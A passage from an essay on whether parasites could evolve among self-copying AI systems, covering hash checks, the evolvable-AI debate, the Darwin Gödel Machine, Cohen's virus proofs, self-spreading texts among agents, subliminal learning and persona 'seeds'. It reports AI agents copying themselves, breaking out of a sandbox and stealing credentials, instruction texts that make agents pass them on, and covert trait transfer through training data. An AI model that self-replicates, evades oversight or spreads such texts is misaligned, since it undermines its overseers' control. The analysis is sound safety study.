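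If every small mutation stopped an engineered replicator from working, it would be as isolated as the replicators van Nimwegen imagined. Koonin and colleagues assume that replicators tolerate some change, which is reasonable for RNA but need not hold for machines. In Tierra, for example, Ray had to avoid machine code that was too fragile.

The Foresight comment also objects that even a brittle machine could evolve if its instructions are highly compressed. Mutations act on the instructions, not directly on the parts, so changing one bit might widen the pipe and everything attached to it. For safe replicators, Freitas and Merkle instead recommend a blueprint of the finished machine, because a step-by-step recipe for building it lets one mutation have effects of many different sizes.

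Drexler's argument fits AI models less well than it fits pipes and valves. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and a slight change to one of them usually does little harm. Wang and colleagues found that faulty processors tend to corrupt a number's least significant digits. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *SDCs in the Wild* that large language models tolerate numerical errors well enough to make hardware faults harder to detect. A trained model, like an organism, may therefore have many slightly different variants that also work. But if copies are checked against a hash, even a harmless change causes a copy to be rejected.

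### Accurate copying and selection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more quantitative case in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Yudkowsky was replying to the claim that natural selection is unavoidable wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. The reply starts from Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait).

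Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If all the replicators are nearly identical, or all leave nearly the same number of offspring, the covariance between their traits and their number of offspring is close to zero, so selection changes almost nothing.

Corporations compete, fail and sometimes create new companies, but a new company inherits little of its parent's character. Yudkowsky argues that the effects of selection fade within a few generations. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a useful gene lasts long enough for other genes to build on it. Yudkowsky estimates that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population.

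Tiny self-copying machines could copy their instructions at least as accurately, so Yudkowsky looks for a way to remove the variation instead. The Foresight Institute had proposed encrypting the instructions so that one flipped bit would scramble the whole decrypted text. Each new machine would get a digital copy of the original instructions, so a mistake in assembling it would not normally pass to its descendants. Some common encryption methods would not work, because flipping one encrypted bit would change only the matching bit of the decrypted instructions.

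Some assembly mistakes could still reproduce themselves. A faulty robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even though the instructions had not changed. Yudkowsky compares this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold, and doubts that such mistakes would help a machine multiply much faster. In his example, a normal machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a faulty one every 999.99999 seconds. If the faulty machines began as one in a million, they would need about two billion generations, or 63,000 years of constant doubling, to match the normal ones in number. But after only 166 doublings, a single machine would have about as many descendants as the Earth has atoms, so selection could continue only if machines kept dying and making room for new ones.

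These conditions are a good reason to doubt that such machines would evolve complex new abilities, but a weaker reason to doubt that parasites would arise, because a parasite can arise by losing something. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a related point, imagining machines that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. One mutation that disabled this circuit could start runaway growth without any new complexity. The encryption might prevent that mutation, but slow selection would not.

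Engineered copying can make accidental variants extremely rare, but it also protects any variant that gets through from later damage. If a changed program passes the check, or if somebody approves the change, the computer will copy it as faithfully as it copied the original. This can help the variant evolve further, since Yudkowsky lists accurate inheritance over many generations among the requirements for complex adaptation.

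### What a check can miss

A check detects changes only in the data it covers. An AI system may combine a model whose hash never changes with stored notes, instructions and other programs that nobody checks. If the system passes these on to its copies, the copies can inherit differences even though the model stays the same.

The calculation with 10⁵⁰ copies also assumes that the checker works. At Alibaba Cloud, a few faulty processors sometimes miscalculated checksums, which led an application to treat good data as corrupted and request it repeatedly. That failure wastes time but is fairly safe, because a miscalculated hash is very unlikely to match the correct one by chance. A fault in the final step, which compares the two hashes, is more dangerous because the result can be a single bit, and one wrong bit could let a corrupted copy pass.

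Suppose one copy in a million is corrupted, and a faulty final step in the check lets through one bad copy in 10¹⁵. Among 10⁵⁰ copies, about 10²⁹ bad ones would go undetected, however long the hash was. Three checkers with this failure rate would reduce the expected number to about 0.1 if they failed independently. But checkers with the same design might share a flaw, in which case using three would help much less.

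A matching hash shows that a copy is the same as the original, which is no help if the original is flawed. Hardware faults during training can create such flaws. According to *TrainSDC*, some errors fade as training goes on, but others bias later updates and do lasting damage. If engineers save the damaged model and calculate its hash, every later copy will pass the check.

Zheng and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance started ten training runs from the same saved model. A defective GPU made the model's error jump suddenly in several runs, at different points each time, while the other runs went normally. Standard tests missed more than 60 per cent of such GPUs, so the team built a system that runs the same training step on two groups of machines and compares hashes of the results. This slowed training by about 3 per cent. But the comparison starts only after something looks wrong,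 so an error with no obvious effect could still end up in every copy. Random damage is more likely to make a model worse than to turn it into a parasite, but copying would spread a harmful mistake in the design or training data just as accurately.

Checks help least when systems learn after copying, because their differences are intentional. Freitas and Merkle warn that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more sources, pass more versatile memories to their offspring or exchange information with other kinds of replicator. Deliberate changes can also be much larger than mutations. Yudkowsky notes that people supply corporations with complex designed changes that would take natural selection many generations to produce, and AI systems that redesign their successors could do the same.

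When a system stores what it has learned in its model, the model no longer matches its original hash. Its owner can restore the old version and lose the learning, or record a new hash and protect the changed version. The hash cannot show whether the change was useful or harmful, so somebody has to judge that before making more copies.

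## Are AI systems under the kind of selection that breeds parasites?

Koonin and colleagues assume that nobody chooses which replicators multiply, but people have so far done most of the choosing among AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, treated this difference as unimportant in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI development meets the three standard conditions for natural selection: systems differ, some spread more than others, and the features that help them spread carry over to their successors. Competition between companies and between states, he argued, would then favour systems that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

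The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and often produces meek animals. In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry renewed the evolutionary warning in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a biologist who helped devise the stochastic corrector. Boudry answered them in the same journal in July with a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, and the three published a short response.

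### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. Evolution requires units of information that get copied and that vary in ways that affect how many copies are made. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), in which the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks discusses the paper, says today's models already qualify because developers copy them, change their parameters and training data, and reuse the versions that do well.

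The disagreement is mainly about who does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. Programmers have worked this way for decades. They have evolved better prompts for language models, and in one project, AutoML-Zero, they evolved short programs from basic arithmetic and arrived again at some core ideas of machine learning. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a goal, and variants multiply if they can get resources, persist and avoid removal, as in Tierra.

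Suppose one version of a program uses its spare computing time for its owner's work and another uses it to copy itself. An owner who controls copying will keep the first and delete the second, but if no one controls copying, the second will soon be more common, whether or not it is useful. This is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect selfish behaviour by default in an ecosystem. Such behaviour requires neither intelligence nor malice. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts two of their examples: the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of far more complex animals in ways that help it spread, and the cyanobacteria whose oxygen made much of the Earth hostile to earlier life.

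They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. A language model might work out which function it needs in order to spread, find suitable code on the internet and add it, much as a bacterium can acquire a resistance gene from another species. Checksums would do little to prevent this, because the changes are deliberate.

The April paper said that experiments in open-ended self-improvement remained in sandboxes, that no known agent could fully replicate itself, and that people still maintained the machines. By July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, were citing studies in which AI systems had copied themselves without an explicit prompt and had exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. The reply said this behaviour makes an ecosystem scenario possible, but did not present it as a product of evolution.

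### Control that selects for escape

Imperfect control can make matters worse. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control on reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way, and pesticides for resistant insects.

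Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running, and 100 more have a heritable change that hides them from most searches. Before each sweep, every copy becomes 20, and the sweep then deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies and 90 per cent of the hidden ones. About 20,200 copies remain after the first sweep and 800 after the second, so the campaign looks very successful at first. After the third sweep 808 remain, nearly all of them hidden, and the number of hidden copies doubles with every further sweep.

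But imperfect control can still work. If each copy became only five between sweeps, the number of hidden copies would halve each time and both kinds would die out. Control succeeds if the sweeps remove even the most resistant variant faster than it multiplies, and finish before a more resistant one appears. Smallpox vaccination eradicated the disease without reaching everyone.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the case in the July letter, Boudry accepts the resistance argument. He thinks self-copying AI will probably get loose at some point, by accident or through deliberate release, and would be very hard to stamp out. But he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because hackers and defenders have fought over computer viruses for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites in nature rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He allows one exception,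 an AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

The history of computer viruses is weaker evidence than it seems. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because their copies do not vary. Some viruses alter their own code, but the important improvements have come from human programmers, so defenders have had little experience of a program that evolves by itself. The comparison with natural parasites omits hosts that their parasites wiped out, and in the models of Berezovskaya and colleagues, undefended replicators and their parasites regularly disappeared together.

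### The case for domestication

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated by this standard. Companies decide which systems to develop and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Customers and regulators mostly want AI systems to be obedient and helpful, so a system that showed signs of selfishness would be at a disadvantage.

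Boudry and Friederich claim that domestication changes what we should expect to evolve, even where competition is fierce. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents ruin companies. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. They also don't claim that domestication makes AI safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

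Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that this picture depends on central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and the users, hobbyists and competitors who do so may select for engagement, offensive power or the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners created today's crops and breeds without a common plan, and the results diverged because they wanted different things. A criminal who breeds a deceptive AI does harm, but the deceptiveness comes from the criminal's wishes.

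This is a good answer to the charge that decentralised selection must be blind, but it does less to rule out traits that nobody wants, because breeders do not choose every trait they get. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's "unconscious selection", in which people who just keep their favourite animals change the breed without meaning to.

The disagreement about intelligence is harder to settle. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping from farmers, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may be just what a system needs to escape human control. Boudry replies that chess programs have long been stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to switch off. But chess programs are a poor guide to more general systems. Boudry and Friederich note in their joint paper that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it was trained, and they expect companies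 to have strong incentives to build systems that do have such a conception.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that people can test a complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while a billion uses will produce about a thousand disasters. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked this way for millennia, knowing nothing of genetics. They did, but the method sometimes failed. The joint paper mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. This history shows, as Boudry argues, that selection by outward behaviour isn't blind, but it offers little reassurance about faults that seldom show.

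The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry regards deceptive output from language models as an imitation of the people who wrote their training text. He argues that a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, and that when a laboratory notices deception, it trains the model to stop. The resistance argument applies to that training too. If training removes only the deception that testers can see, later versions may keep the rest. Boudry and Friederich say a Darwinian explanation would need such deception to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Müller and colleagues' one-page reply gives no such reason and relies a good deal on the precautionary principle.

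If AI systems left human control, selection among them would not necessarily become blind. Boudry and Friederich point out that systems able to reflect on themselves could plan their own evolution, perhaps better than people could. An AI would then do the breeding, and an AI civilization could be thoroughly domesticated without any humans in it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss one working system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry count it among the techniques edging closer to an ecosystem scenario, while Boudry considers it ordinary breeding. It is named after a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change instead.

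The system breeds coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each round it picks a parent, which examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to produce a child. The system then tests the child on a set of programming problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in the SWE-bench test, compared with 20 per cent for the original. In a separate run on another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

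The agent's own code varies, including its tools and the way it organises its work, while the language model inside it stays the same. One lineage, for example, gained a tool that could replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. A child inherits its parent's entire code plus the latest change, so useful features accumulate. The changes are deliberate from the start.

Zhang and colleagues chose the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests and wrote its rule for picking parents, which the agents cannot alter. Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, which rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. An agent therefore gains nothing by holding on to memory, hiding from the researchers or copying itself more often. Boudry is right about who does the selecting in this system. He borrows a comparison from the chatbot Claude, which likened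 the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria under antibiotics.

However, the process selects agents only by their test scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety, the process could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, kept a record of every lineage and found no sign of malicious behaviour.

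The design also gives parasites very little opportunity to spread. The archive admits only agents that can still edit code, which they must do to make children. It would reject an agent that had lost this ability and relied on others to supply it, much as a checking replicase would reject a strand without the replicase gene. Each child has a single parent, and agents never exchange code. In bacterial terms, the transfer rate is zero, so harmful code can persist only if its lineage does well for other reasons.

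Newer systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that applies to a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This is closer to how evolution works, but the researchers still define the measure. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. The change to watch for is an agent gaining the ability to edit the test or the rule that picks parents, because it could then have more descendants without doing anything its makers value.

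### What blind selection would look like

Both sides accept that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that after many generations it would produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. In his July essay, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He still objects to the precautionary principle, which he blames for the needless harm caused by opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further than a ban on release and want complete central control over how AI systems reproduce.

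To look for signs that such selection has begun, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI deployments for five properties: whether they can start new instances of themselves; whether changes to prompts, memories or code persist and pass on; whether something generates such changes; whether rewards or survival favour some variants; and whether the system has access to the outside world, for example through browsers and cloud accounts. They also propose that developers keep lineage records.

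Any kind of evolution, including breeding, meets the criteria on this list. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has heritable changes, a source of variation and selection by benchmark, but it is not evolving outside human control. To find blind selection, one would have to know how many of the copies exist because somebody wanted them.

Suppose people choose a useful tool often enough that each copy becomes 1.2 copies after a month. A slightly worse tool would reach only 1.1 through people's choices, but it also installs itself where nobody asked for it, which adds another 0.2. Starting from equal numbers, the worse tool would be about 2.6 times as common after a year, even though people always preferred the better one. Boudry and Friederich say of house cats, which mostly choose their own mates, that domestication is a matter of degree. Selection likewise becomes blind to the extent that differences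 in unchosen copying outweigh differences in chosen copying.

The strongest evidence would be a heritable trait that spreads while the people in charge are trying to get rid of it. Unauthorised copies alone would not be enough, since selection cannot act on identical copies. A single escape would not be enough either. A reader commenting on Boudry's July essay argued that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed when agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By this reader's account, the agents stole credentials and used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. Such a break-in is a serious failure of containment, but it would be blind selection only if altered copies had kept multiplying and the ones that spread best had become more common.

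### Selfish systems and parasites

Even if AI systems did go feral, parasites would not necessarily appear. "Selfish" is used very broadly in this debate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, applies it to any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, including helping people to build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to understand. A genetic parasite is much more specific, because it depends on a host's copying machinery. A rogue AI that carried its own copying code and took over computers would be selfish, but it would be more like a weed than a genetic parasite.

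*Evolvable AI* says in its abstract that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". This claim is too strong for parasitism. The parasite-free populations in Avida were also under blind selection, but no program in them could use another's copying code.

Domestication does not keep parasites out. Corn is an awkward choice for Boudry's comparison because it is full of transposons, even though people have controlled its reproduction for thousands of years. Barbara McClintock discovered transposons by studying corn. A breeder picks plants with good ears and rarely knows or cares what is copying itself inside their genomes. So selection need not be blind to whole organisms, or whole AI systems, for parasites to spread, as long as nobody inspects the parasites themselves.

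Some of the reasons Boudry and Friederich give for doubting that AI evolves in a Darwinian way therefore suggest that parasites are more likely. They note that developers constantly borrow improvements from one another, which tangles the lines of descent and weakens selection on whole systems. Boudry cites Eric Drexler's similar remark that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive. But among microbes, borrowing between lineages is what allows harmful elements to persist. If AI developers or the systems themselves share adapters, tools and memories without checking them, a harmful component could spread in the same way, even through carefully bred systems.

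## What could act as a parasite in an AI civilization?

Strictly, the definition of a genetic parasite covers trivial cases, such as a forgotten log file that goes into every backup of an AI system. The system's software copies the file, the file takes up storage, and later backups inherit any change to it. But the file gets copied only when the whole system does, so it never multiplies faster than its host, and it doesn't return once somebody deletes it. A parasite worth worrying about must also spread to new hosts or multiply inside the ones it has.

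The counterparts of host and replicase depend on what is spreading.

| In a cell | Among programs | Among agents that exchange text | Among models trained on other models' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A computer and its programs | The agent that reads the text | The model that learns from the data |
| Replicase | The functions that write files | The agent's ability to store, rewrite and send text | The generation of data and the training of the next model |
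| Recognition signal | A form the computer accepts as a program | Wording that leads the agent to pass the text on | Whatever gets the data past the developers' filter |
| Horizontal transfer | Shared files | Messages and shared notes | Training on data from another lineage |

The analogy is weakest for the recognition signal. A replicase binds a particular sequence, but an agent responds to meaning, so many different wordings could have the same effect, and blocking one would do little to stop the others.

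### What Cohen proved about computer viruses

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) shows how far a parasite could spread among programs. It defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. A virus can reach everything connected to its starting point if users share information, recipients can pass it on, and computers can treat any data as instructions. For example, if Ann shares files with Ben, and Ben shares files with Cara, a virus in Ann's files can reach Cara even if she has never dealt with Ann.

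This is only a limit on where a virus could spread, and a real one may not get that far. But when Cohen tested one on a Unix computer in 1983, with the administrators' permission, each of five attacks gained full control of the system in under an hour, the fastest in under five minutes. Cohen later measured sharing on another system and found that a few users seemed to account for most of it. Protecting those users could greatly slow a virus.

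*Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) already contained Cohen's other well-known result, that no program can tell viruses from all other programs without error. Suppose a program D could do this. Somebody could then write a program C that runs D on C itself, does nothing if D outputs "virus", and infects other programs if D outputs "not a virus". D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

The proof does not rule out a detector that catches every virus but also flags some harmless programs. Labelling every program a virus would achieve this, but it would make the computer unusable. A list of approved hashes is more practical, and it lets the computer refuse C without working out what C would do. The computer would also refuse many harmless programs, and somebody would still have to judge each new program before approving it.

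Restricted systems can avoid the problem. C has to be able to alter other programs, and a system that never lets one program alter another has no viruses to detect. Isolation also works, since nothing can spread between systems that share nothing. Cohen describes a compromise in which the computer counts how many times information has passed from one user to another and rejects it if the count exceeds a limit. If the limit is one, a user can accept a file from a trusted colleague without worrying about whom the colleague trusts.

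These restrictions are hard to enforce precisely, because tracing exactly which information has influenced which file is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in general. Practical systems therefore overestimate contamination, and Cohen argues that they drift towards isolation as they mark more and more files as unusable. Secrecy rules make this worse, because if secrets may not flow down a level and untrusted information may not flow up, nothing can cross between levels.

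Cohen's example of a safe channel is a mail system that can only display messages, so nothing gets through except by way of the person reading them. In an AI civilization, the reader would be a program. A language model that acts on its mail can treat any message as an instruction, so the same channel would no longer be safe.

Computer viruses can meet the strict definition of a genetic parasite, but not all do. Cohen imagines one that would help its host by asking permission and then compressing the programs it infects, which could save more than half the space they take up. Harmful viruses show that parasites can live among engineered programs, but people wrote those viruses. Cohen dismisses the idea that a virus might arise by chance, comparing it to monkeys at keyboards. The shortest viruses in Cohen's experiments took up just under 100 bytes, and there are about 10²⁴¹ different sequences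 of 100 bytes.

That comparison is a little too reassuring. Replicators appeared far more easily in the soups of random programs, and RNA parasites arise from hosts that lose something rather than from random letters. Cohen notes that a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, counts as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. A fault in software that already copies code is a more plausible origin for a parasite than a random string of bytes.

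### Text that agents pass on

An agent that uses a language model can store text it has read and send it to other agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text could spread by persuading agents to save it and pass it on. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with the text. In the other, agents exchanged messages in pairs, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Some texts promoted an idea, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy, while others asked for a particular action.

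When a text asked for an action, the first carrier passed it on in 61 per cent of meetings. Of the later carriers, 88 per cent had saved the text among their standing instructions, and they passed it on 55 per cent of the time. The rest had saved it elsewhere and passed it on 17 per cent of the time. Overall, later carriers passed it on about half the time, so the text would spread if each carrier met more than two agents that didn't yet have it.

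The texts also changed as they spread. Over ten meetings, one that promoted American technological dominance turned into a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. Another, about the rights of AI systems, lost its position on rights and kept little more than the idea of a chain of minds. Texts whose content faded like this kept spreading just as well. Defective viruses similarly lose their genes but keep the signals needed for copying.

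Variation and inheritance are therefore clear in these experiments, but selection is less so. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred the texts by having a language model rewrite them, measuring how well each version spread and keeping the best. They also report some evidence that texts adapted on their own in longer runs. The texts certainly harmed their hosts by diverting them from their work. In one run, agents that were supposed to be writing ordinary software planned a project to translate whale sounds.

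Whether a text spread depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful texts generally spread less than benign ones. A short warning about ideas that promote their own spread made agents almost immune. When the researchers bred new texts to get past the warning, the one example they show succeeded only about one time in twenty. Warned agents often persuaded carriers to delete the text, so resistance could spread too.

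Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to March 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed designed to make other agents repeat them. None had clearly spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting at the same regular intervals produced most of the traffic, and the other agents stopped soon after those accounts did. Their breeding method also failed on a private copy of the network, where agents trusted posts less than direct messages and saw the text mixed in with unrelated posts.

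*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a separate demonstration in which text spread through up to five agents in succession. The text weakened mainly because its meaning degraded as models passed it on. In experiments, such text meets the definition of a parasite. But people designed it, and the search of Moltbook suggests that it had not yet become established among agents in ordinary use.

### Traits that pass through training data

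In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mention them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may now say cats.

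Subliminal learning is real but unreliable. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 9 per cent before training. The figure was 13 per cent without the opening instructions that had accompanied its training data. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. They therefore call it an unstable channel, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in seven new tasks and treats it as a general phenomenon.

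A trait has to last longer than one round of training to be a parasite. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They trained each generation from a fresh copy of the same base model, using numbers produced by the previous generation. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The base model, without this training, never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average, so the trait was inherited but fading.

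This experiment could not favour one variant over another, because each model had only one successor. But the filter could cause selection if developers pooled data from many models, because those whose output passed more often would have more influence on the next generation. Eight teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions all mentioned owls in every answer, yet the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. The trait died out in a lineage whose teacher mostly answered in words. With pooled data, a trait that made its carriers' output more likely to pass would have an advantage, although Vo and colleagues did not find that a love of owls had this effect.

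A preference for owls is also harmless. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the traits passed on in subliminal learning may be benign or harmful and need not make the student perform worse. Until somebody shows a trait that spreads despite harming the models that carry it, subliminal learning is more a possible route for parasites than an example of one. Their spread could be hard to detect. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements inside the models still detected the preference. Those measurements required the original teachers for comparison.

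### Personas that users spread

The candidate most often called a parasite involves human users. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbots that took on mystical personas, many of them preoccupied with spirals and their own awareness. Most cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they became common in April 2025. Users posted what Lopez calls seeds, which are prompts for bringing out a similar persona in another chatbot, and spores, which are records for restarting a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced such a persona, even on the newer ChatGPT 5.

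Lopez looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. In the comments on the essay, Lopez mentions 115 recorded cases and estimates the total at between 2,000 and tens of thousands. The phenomenon declined but did not end in August 2025, around the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o. We would expect a parasite with a narrow range of hosts to depend on one model like this, but we would see the same pattern if GPT-4o simply tended to produce these characters.

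Lopez reserves the word "parasite" for personas that harm their users, mainly by encouraging false beliefs. One reader objected that nobody had the data to call most cases clearly parasitic, and the essay now says that they seem so to Lopez. Another argued that users who help a persona out of sympathy are misguided altruists, not hosts. Lopez replied that a host's consent is irrelevant, which is right if "parasite" has its biological meaning. Lopez's claim about the amount of harm is weaker, because it is based on reading people's posts.

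It is also unclear what is replicating. According to *Persona Parasitology*, the replicator is an underlying pattern of information, and the persona is more like a symptom. So a persona could be sincere and friendly while the pattern behind it spreads at the user's expense. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that harm will depend on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship needs the user to stay well, but if it spreads through future training data, the user only has to post it online.

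*Persona Parasitology* predicts that, if selection is strong, distinct strains should have appeared by late 2026, each suited to its own route of transmission. Testing this would require records of which persona came from which, and Lopez's cases do not provide them. Similar themes are poor evidence of common descent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that language models asked to write self-spreading texts used much the same themes from the start. Consciousness and persistence, for example, appeared in 96 per cent of newly written texts and 99 per cent of those that survived selection. Models may therefore keep producing similar personas that do not descend from one another.

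Users change seeds and copy them into new conversations, so there is variation and probably some inheritance. Nobody has measured selection among seeds, and it would be hard to separate from users' own taste. Boudry and his critics are divided by the same difficulty when they debate whether selection among AI systems is blind.

### Would AI systems need to exchange anything?

Bacteria may need to exchange genes to escape Muller's ratchet, but an AI civilization with good backups would not. Even if every running copy of a program deteriorated, its owner could restore the best version from storage.

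Backups help less against parasites than against random damage. Cohen warned that if a virus waits a long time before doing anything noticeable, the backups made in the meantime will contain it too. If a parasite hides for six months, its host can go back to an older copy and lose six months of learning, or keep what it has learned and risk keeping the parasite. Restoring one machine at a time may also fail, because machines that are still infected can reinfect the restored ones.

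Learning has something like a ratchet too. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse, which researchers call model collapse. But developers can prevent this by mixing in real data, and an isolated AI civilization could keep its original data for this purpose. It could also make new observations, such as thermometer readings, which are not replicators and don't have to come from another AI.

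So AI systems, perhaps unlike some bacteria, don't strictly need exchange, but they would have a strong reason to want it. Suppose a thousand copies of a system each spend a month learning a different skill. If they share what they learn, each soon has a thousand skills. A copy learning alone at the same speed would need more than 80 years. Cohen likewise rejected isolation as a general solution because it means giving up the benefits of other people's work. Software updates and trade with other systems would also keep channels open.

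Those channels can be limited to certain kinds of message. A system could accept a mathematical proof and give it only to a proof checker, which tests each step and does nothing else. But restricting the form of a message is not enough if the receiver trains on it, since subliminal learning shows that even lists of numbers can transmit a preference.

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), hidden traits transfer most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model, though they can cross between different models if the questions used to make the data cover a broad range of topics. A civilization made of copies of one trusted model would therefore lack a barrier that a more varied one would have. But the effect's consistency may also help defenders. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* finds that a hidden trait changes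 a model's parameters in nearly the same way whatever the training data, and uses this to find and block the trait without knowing what it is.

Some channels may also be open unintentionally. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another. Occasional leaks might not transfer a parasite often enough for it to persist. But a parasite that reaches many agents through a single leak could do harm long before it died out.

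## Could a unified AI civilization keep its defences up indefinitely?

A civilization that needs exchange could still keep out most parasites if it kept checking what it received. Microbes are bad at keeping up such defences. Koonin and colleagues note that microbes lose defence genes significantly more often than other genes. Losing most other genes does more harm, whereas cells that lose a defence they aren't using can outbreed the rest.

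Under a singleton, a program without the defence could not outbreed the others unless the singleton chose to copy it, so defences would disappear only through decisions, faults or neglect. A singleton could also prepare for a parasite that doesn't exist yet, which natural selection cannot do.

Suppose a defence uses 1 per cent of a civilization's output each year, and a successful invasion would destroy 50 years' output. The defence is worth having if invasions would otherwise come more often than once in 5,000 years. Natural selection would remove a defence with the same burden after several hundred generations without parasites, however large the eventual loss.

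The singleton would have to estimate that risk, though, and a long period without parasites could mean either that the threat has gone or that the defence is stopping them. To find out which, it could count the attempts that the defence blocks, or switch the defence off in an isolated copy of part of the civilization and see whether parasites appear.

### The case for lasting defence

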